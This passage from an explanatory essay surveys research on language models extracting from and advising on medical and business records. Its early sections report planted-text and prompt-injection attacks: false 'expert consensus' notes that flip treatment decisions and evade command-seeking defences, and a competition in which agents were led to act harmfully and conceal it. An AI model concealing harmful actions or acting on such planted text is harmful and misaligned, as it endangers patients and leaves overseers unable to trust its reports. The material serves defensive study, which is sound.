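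*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 open models, most of them now old, with text planted in either the user's question or a retrieved document. When the text was in the question, 64.2% to 98.5% of the answers could have caused severe harm, compared with 1.6% to 64.1% when it was in a document. The two sets used different medical questions, so the location of the text may not explain the whole gap. The highest figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted an answer as harmful whenever the grading model's verdict was unusable, which happened in about 27% of gradings.

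With planted text in a document, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B both gave answers with at least moderate potential for harm 59.4% of the time. The potential for harm was severe in 1.6% of Qwen's answers and 37.5% of Llama's, so counting attacks without their severity would have given a misleading ranking.

The boundary between a false document and a hostile one is less clear in medicine than in the supplier example. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one passage to medical exam cases, and a correct decision changed to the wrong one the attacker wanted in 22% to 61% of cases, depending on the system. Some systems had several agents discuss the case, but this didn't consistently help because every agent had read the same passage.

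Some of the passages contained no instruction. One note attributed a wrong treatment decision to expert consensus, much as a real note might record a specialist's opinion. Defences that look for commands find none in such a note, and even against the best existing defence it succeeded in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with another.

Sakib and colleagues then took cases where the system had followed the planted text and asked the same model to check that text against the patient's symptoms and test results. It rejected the text in 84% to 89% of them. As with GPT-5 and the invented details, the model could often recognize the falsehood but didn't check for it while doing another task. The researchers used this result to build a defence that separates a patient's findings from the judgements in the record, removes any judgement the findings don't support, and has the system decide again.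 The attack's success rate on these cases fell to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy without an attack changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. But the defence relies on the findings, so it offers much less protection if somebody has changed the creatinine value itself.

### What restricted output prevents

Restricting a model's output limits what planted text can achieve, provided that a program enforces the restriction:

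| The model returns | A program can rule out | Planted text can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | New wording | Wrong or missing lines, or printing of the planted line |
| Fixed fields | Extra fields and forbidden values | A false but permitted value, or a blank |
| Written advice | Very little | Almost any recommendation |
| Actions through tools | Tools the model doesn't have | Misuse of the tools it has |

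In the business-document tests, the models received the required format, but attacks on that format still succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials, depending on the task. A program that rejected every record with the wrong fields would have stopped those attacks from reaching a database, but it would have accepted a false price in the right field.

Further checks leave the attacker fewer choices, but still some. A rule against prices below one dollar would catch the one-cent quote but not a quote that is 10% too low. A rule that every value must appear in the source would miss the false price, because the planted text is part of the source. A link to the supporting passage helps more, if someone opens it and can see the planted text on the page. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, which would catch both false prices and typing mistakes unless the same attacker or error has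 reached all of them.

Fixed fields can also protect the next system. Suppose a second model recommends treatment and sees only the completed form, not the note. If each field holds a number, a date or a choice from a short list, a planted sentence can't reach the second model. A free-text field for "other remarks" would let the sentence through. Even without one, the false value still gets through, and the second model will reason correctly from it to a bad recommendation.

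A single wrong field in an extractor's output can do harm. Suppose a prescribing program blocks thalidomide only when the field "pregnant" contains "yes". A false "no" removes that protection. But the form cannot recommend the drug, so the attack also depends on someone mistakenly prescribing it for that patient. An attack on an adviser can supply both the dangerous idea and an argument for it, so it only requires someone to accept the advice.

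This difference shrinks when the attacker can choose the field. With the invented clinic's original inputs, the expected harm is 0.025 per wrong field and 0.5 per bad recommendation, a ratio of 20 to 1. Those are averages for accidental errors, most of which fall on fields that hardly matter. An attacker would pick a field that people rely on, such as a drug allergy. If staff still miss half the errors in that field, people act on half of the missed ones, and the severity is 10, the expected harm is

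0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5

per false value, the same as for an equally severe piece of bad advice. Extraction keeps its advantage only if attacks on it succeed less often, or if the form has no field with that much influence.

A hostile document can do more harm through a model that can act than through one that only extracts or advises. An extractor with no tools can't send a file or delete a record, whatever instructions the document contains. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents that could use tools, write code or operate a computer. An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and conceal it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. If attempts were independent, 140 attempts against the most resistant model would have about an even chance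 of producing at least one success. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of agents, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average.

However, restricting a model to extraction can make it less safe when a document is false but not hostile. A strict extractor has to repeat the cold-milk advice because it is in the note. An adviser told to be cautious might object to it, as GPT-5 did to most of the invented details. Developers could give the extractor a yes/no field for "this entry looks medically wrong", so that it can flag a doubtful entry without writing free text. They would have to measure how often it flags correct entries, and an attacker could plant text meant to switch that field off too.

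## Ambiguous, conflicting and missing information

A record can lack a single right answer even when nobody has mistyped a value or planted a falsehood. Here are some invented additions to the file of the woman with knee pain:

> Phone advice, 3 June. Hold ibuprofen and lisinopril if dizzy.
>
> Clinic, 10 June. Penicillin: rash as a child. Creatinine 1.6, was 1.0 in March.
>
> Hospital letter, 12 June. No known drug allergies.

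Suppose a model has to fill in three fields: whether the patient takes ibuprofen, her drug allergies, and the cause of the rise in creatinine. In the phone advice, "if dizzy" could reasonably apply to both drugs, in which case she may still be taking ibuprofen, or only to lisinopril, in which case she should have stopped ibuprofen on 3 June. The two allergy entries conflict, and the file gives no cause for the rise in creatinine.

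For each field, the model can choose a value, report the problem or abstain. If it chooses the hospital's allergy entry because it is newer, it assumes that somebody there asked about the rash and ruled out an allergy. Reporting both entries takes up a doctor's time. Leaving the field empty is simpler, but the next doctor may take a blank to mean no allergies. The best option depends on how people will use the form and how much harm each mistake could cause, so the model has to weigh consequences much as an adviser would. When records conflict like this, even a plain allergy field calls for judgement, although its definition doesn't require it as the definition of "disease behaviour" in Crohn's disease does.

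Real documents have the same problems. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* describes leaflets that covered several strengths of a drug without making clear which dosing instructions applied to which strength, so there was no single correct dose to extract. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model rates the reliability of each entry in a patient's record. It gives less weight to a two-year-old medication list but does not discount an allergy, however long ago it was recorded. That approach would keep the childhood rash, which seems sensible, but it relies on a medical opinion about which facts go out of date.

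### Benchmarks with deficient sources

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on about 4,900 questions, each with a text of several paragraphs. For 2,400 questions, a language model had edited the text to remove the answer. One such text gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who used transit in 2015, but the question is about 2009. For another 1,500, the editing model had added a second version of the text that supported a different answer. The texts for the remaining 1,000 each contradicted a well-known fact, such as that wood is not magnetic. The prompt told the tested models to use only the text, and to answer "unknown" if the information was missing or "conflict" if the text supported more than one answer.

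When the answer was missing, accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original texts. Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. Asking models to explain their reasoning raised accuracy, but the best model reached only 71.8%. Accuracy on conflicting texts varied more, from an average of 5.8% for the Phi-3 models to 89% for the GPT-4 models.

GPT-4o gave the text's answer only 47.5% of the time when the text contradicted known facts, although it answered 96.3% of these questions correctly from memory. An extractor should give the text's answer here, even though an adviser that did so would be wrong. GPT-4o may have done so much worse than most models in the *Three Regimes* experiments because these FaithEval questions were multiple choice, so the familiar answer was one of the options.

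*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered more reasons to abstain, including false premises, matters of opinion and missing details. In one example, a dog owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Across 20 datasets, the rate at which models abstained on unanswerable questions ranged from almost zero on MediQ, a set of patient cases with missing information, to nearly 100% on questions that nobody can answer. Some rates were low even though a caveat counted as abstaining.

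Larger models were hardly better. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often made up the missing detail. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A small language model graded the answers and was right 88% of the time on a hand-checked sample, so minor differences between models mean little.

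Results for newer models are mixed. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of answerable medical questions correctly but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the 162 unanswerable ones. It had no warning that some questions were unanswerable. In an earlier test on the same question set, such warnings raised the share of unanswerable questions for which GPT-4o chose that option from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%.

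Those questions test memory, and models seem to do better when given a document. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, an industry test updated in August 2026, asked for figures that were missing from a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. It may be easier to notice that a figure is completely absent than to reject a near miss, such as the 2015 commuter data.

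Models more often fail to mention conflicts. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models by putting two contradictory facts into one text and asking for a person's name. When the text was about 1,000 words long, nearly every reply gave one name without mentioning the other. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found that models given two incompatible sets of instructions raised the problem in 96% of replies when asked about it directly, but in only half of their ordinary replies. That test didn't involve conflicting documents, but GPT-5 showed a similar pattern with invented medical details.

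A separate step that looks for disagreements may therefore work better than relying on the model to mention them. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection and sends possible conflicts to a person, who can keep either version or both. The threshold for flagging is deliberately low because a false alarm only gives that person one extra decision to make, while a missed conflict lets a contradiction into the collection unnoticed.

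### Conflicting notes in a heart registry

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction from unprocessed hospital records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions for a US registry of heart procedures, and Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the easier ones. The test covered 25 patients and 4,214 answers. Two certified abstractors independently answered every question, then agreed on a reference answer for each.

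| Type of question | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Medication given or event occurred | 96.1% |
| Condition present | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 93.7% |
| Laboratory and physical measurements | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 76.6% |
| Time of an event | 62.0% |

The models gave the correct time of arrival for only five of the 25 patients. The ambulance handover, the triage note and the nursing intake may each give a different time, so this field is harder to copy than it looks. The researchers had told the models to decline when they were not confident, yet the models answered this question for all 25 patients. Overall, the models declined 43 times and gave about 380 wrong answers, or about 15 per patient.

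The abstractors agreed with each other about 98% of the time, which Matheson and colleagues take as evidence that the hard questions had right answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two questions with the lowest accuracy, arrival time and the reason for the procedure, account for only 50 of the 4,214 answers (1.2%). The abstractors could have disagreed on all 50 and still agreed 98% of the time. The researchers did not record agreement by question, and they acknowledge that easy questions raise the average. All four researchers work for or advise the company that ran the study.

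Copied text can make conflicts between notes harder to resolve. Clinicians quoted in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted that they sometimes forgot to update text they had copied from earlier notes. An old value may then appear in ten notes and its correction in one, so a model that picks the most common value will choose the old one. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often this happens. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes a chart abstraction tool whose developers still had no solution for fields where notes produced conflicting answers.

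### Contract terms with more than one reading

Lawyers can also find two clear but conflicting answers to one question. *Better Call CLAUSE* cites *Coinbase v. Suski*, a US Supreme Court case in which one agreement between the parties sent disputes about arbitration to an arbitrator and another sent them to the courts. A model that reported only one of these clauses would in effect decide the issue that the parties had taken to the Court.

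Sometimes the disagreement is about a single word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a US judge, Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can mean improving how land looks or just maintaining it, and the paper argues that asking a model for the meaning assumes there is only one. A model's interpretation can also change with the wording of the question, according to research cited in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), so two lawyers might get opposite answers about the same clause.

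*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity by asking several people to apply a rule to difficult cases and seeing how much they disagree. Simulated readers gave similar results to human ones in the one field where the researchers compared them. Asking a model directly to rate a text's ambiguity did not work. A contract tool could use this method to flag clauses for a lawyer, but there seems to be no published test of it on clauses that practising lawyers interpret differently.

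### Forms without an "unknown" option

A required field with no "unknown" option needs a value even when the information is missing. In that case, the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, requires the model to enter the form's default value if there is one, and otherwise the first value on the permitted list. If an allergy field had no default and offered "none", "penicillin" and "other", the model would enter "none" for a patient whose record never mentions allergies. The form would be valid, and nobody reading it could tell that the model had found no information.

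Adding an "unknown" option helps only if the model uses it consistently. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had GPT-5.4 nano answer 17 questions about each of 6,500 discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented". "No" meant the summary explicitly ruled something out. Three differently worded prompts produced 24,523 disagreements, of which 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented" and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

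Merging "no" with "not documented" would remove most of these disagreements, but it would also hide whether a patient had no allergies or was never asked. Murin measured consistency, not accuracy, and merged the answers afterwards instead of testing a form with two options, so the results don't show how many wrong values an "unknown" option prevents. In the heart registry, the models could decline but did so only 1% of the time.

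Offering a "conflicting" option can also reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. Adding FaithEval's instruction about conflicts lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. In the test on contradictory names, the prompt had told models to give only the full name. Removing that restriction led models to report more conflicts, but they still missed a large majority.

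### What abstention costs

In an example with invented figures, a model has 1,000 fields to fill in and can roughly estimate how likely it is to be wrong about each. It rates its confidence as high for 700 fields, medium for 200 and low for 100, and its error rates for those groups are 1%, 10% and 40%. Staff fill in any fields the model leaves blank and get 5% of them wrong.

| Fields the model fills in | Model's errors | Fields left for staff | Staff errors | Total errors |
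|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 900 | 27 | 100 | 5 | 32 |
| 700 | 7 | 300 | 15 | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Having staff look up the 100 least certain fields removes 35 errors, about one for every three lookups. Having them look up the next 200 removes only ten more, one for every 20 lookups. That may be worthwhile for drug allergies but probably not for marital status. Giving staff the last 700 fields would add errors, because staff are less accurate on them than the model.

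The benefit depends on the model being unsure about the right fields. Matheson and colleagues suggest estimating uncertainty from how much the answers vary when the same question is asked several times. Making a model more cautious in general can cause it to abstain when it shouldn't. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes altering models' internal activity to make them abstain more. The models then abstained on 88% to 98% of questions where that was appropriate, but also on 64% to 90% of ordinary conversational openers, compared with 8% to 14% before the change. For example, one model replied to "what's up?" by explaining that there was no earlier conversation.

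### Scoring when experts disagree

Suppose two doctors each fill in the same field for 100 patients. They agree on 80 and disagree on 20, and a third doctor settles each disagreement by picking one of the two readings as the reference answer. A model gets 76 of the 80 agreed cases right. On the 20 disputed cases, it always gives one of the two doctors' readings and matches the reference in ten.

The model is 86% accurate when scored against the reference alone, and 96% accurate when either doctor's reading counts as correct. If both readings are defensible in all 20 cases, the stricter score counts ten reasonable answers as errors. But if one doctor missed a page each time and the third doctor corrected the mistake, the lenient score counts ten real errors as correct. Researchers have to find out why the doctors disagreed to know which score to believe.

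Ambiguous, conflicting or missing information can matter more than the model's own mistakes. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, reviewers disagreed with each other in 28 of 300 cases, while failures to extract information accounted for 22. A single clinician's note can also be a poor reference. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

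Scoring rules also have to deal with uncertainty in the answers. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs its checker to count a hedged claim as a contradiction if the reference states the finding outright, and an outright claim as a contradiction if the reference hedges. This catches a summary that turns "possible clot" into "clot", but it also penalizes a cautious model when the doctor who wrote the reference was too sure.

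Some scoring rules reward guessing. *ExtractBench* (July 2026), a benchmark of business documents, gives a model credit for leaving a field empty when the document has no value. When the reference contains a value, a wrong answer loses as much as a blank. With the two allergy entries, picking one at random would match a single-answer reference half the time on average, while leaving the field blank would never match it.

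### Whether advisers ask

A model advising the woman with knee pain could ask whether she has felt dizzy, but a model extracting data from thousands of old records has nobody to ask. Models should therefore have an advantage as advisors when information is missing, provided that they ask useful questions and stop asking at the right point.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested how three models act on incomplete information, using 50 synthetic patients and revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the available information about each. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the information. Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half the cases where it already had all the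 information, though it had not been told that there was no more.

Asking didn't clearly improve Qwen's diagnoses. After receiving the fact it had asked for, it made a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.1% after receiving a randomly chosen fact, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen also did worse overall than when it could only diagnose or abstain:

| Qwen's options | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | No diagnosis |
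|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask once or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 |

Letting Qwen ask for information prevented a net two wrong diagnoses but lost 27 correct ones. Some of the correct diagnoses were lost in cases where Qwen asked for information that wasn't available but that a real patient could have given. Yang and Wu also had no reference standard for when a model should ask or defer, so a careful doctor might also have declined to diagnose some of the other cases that Qwen left undiagnosed.
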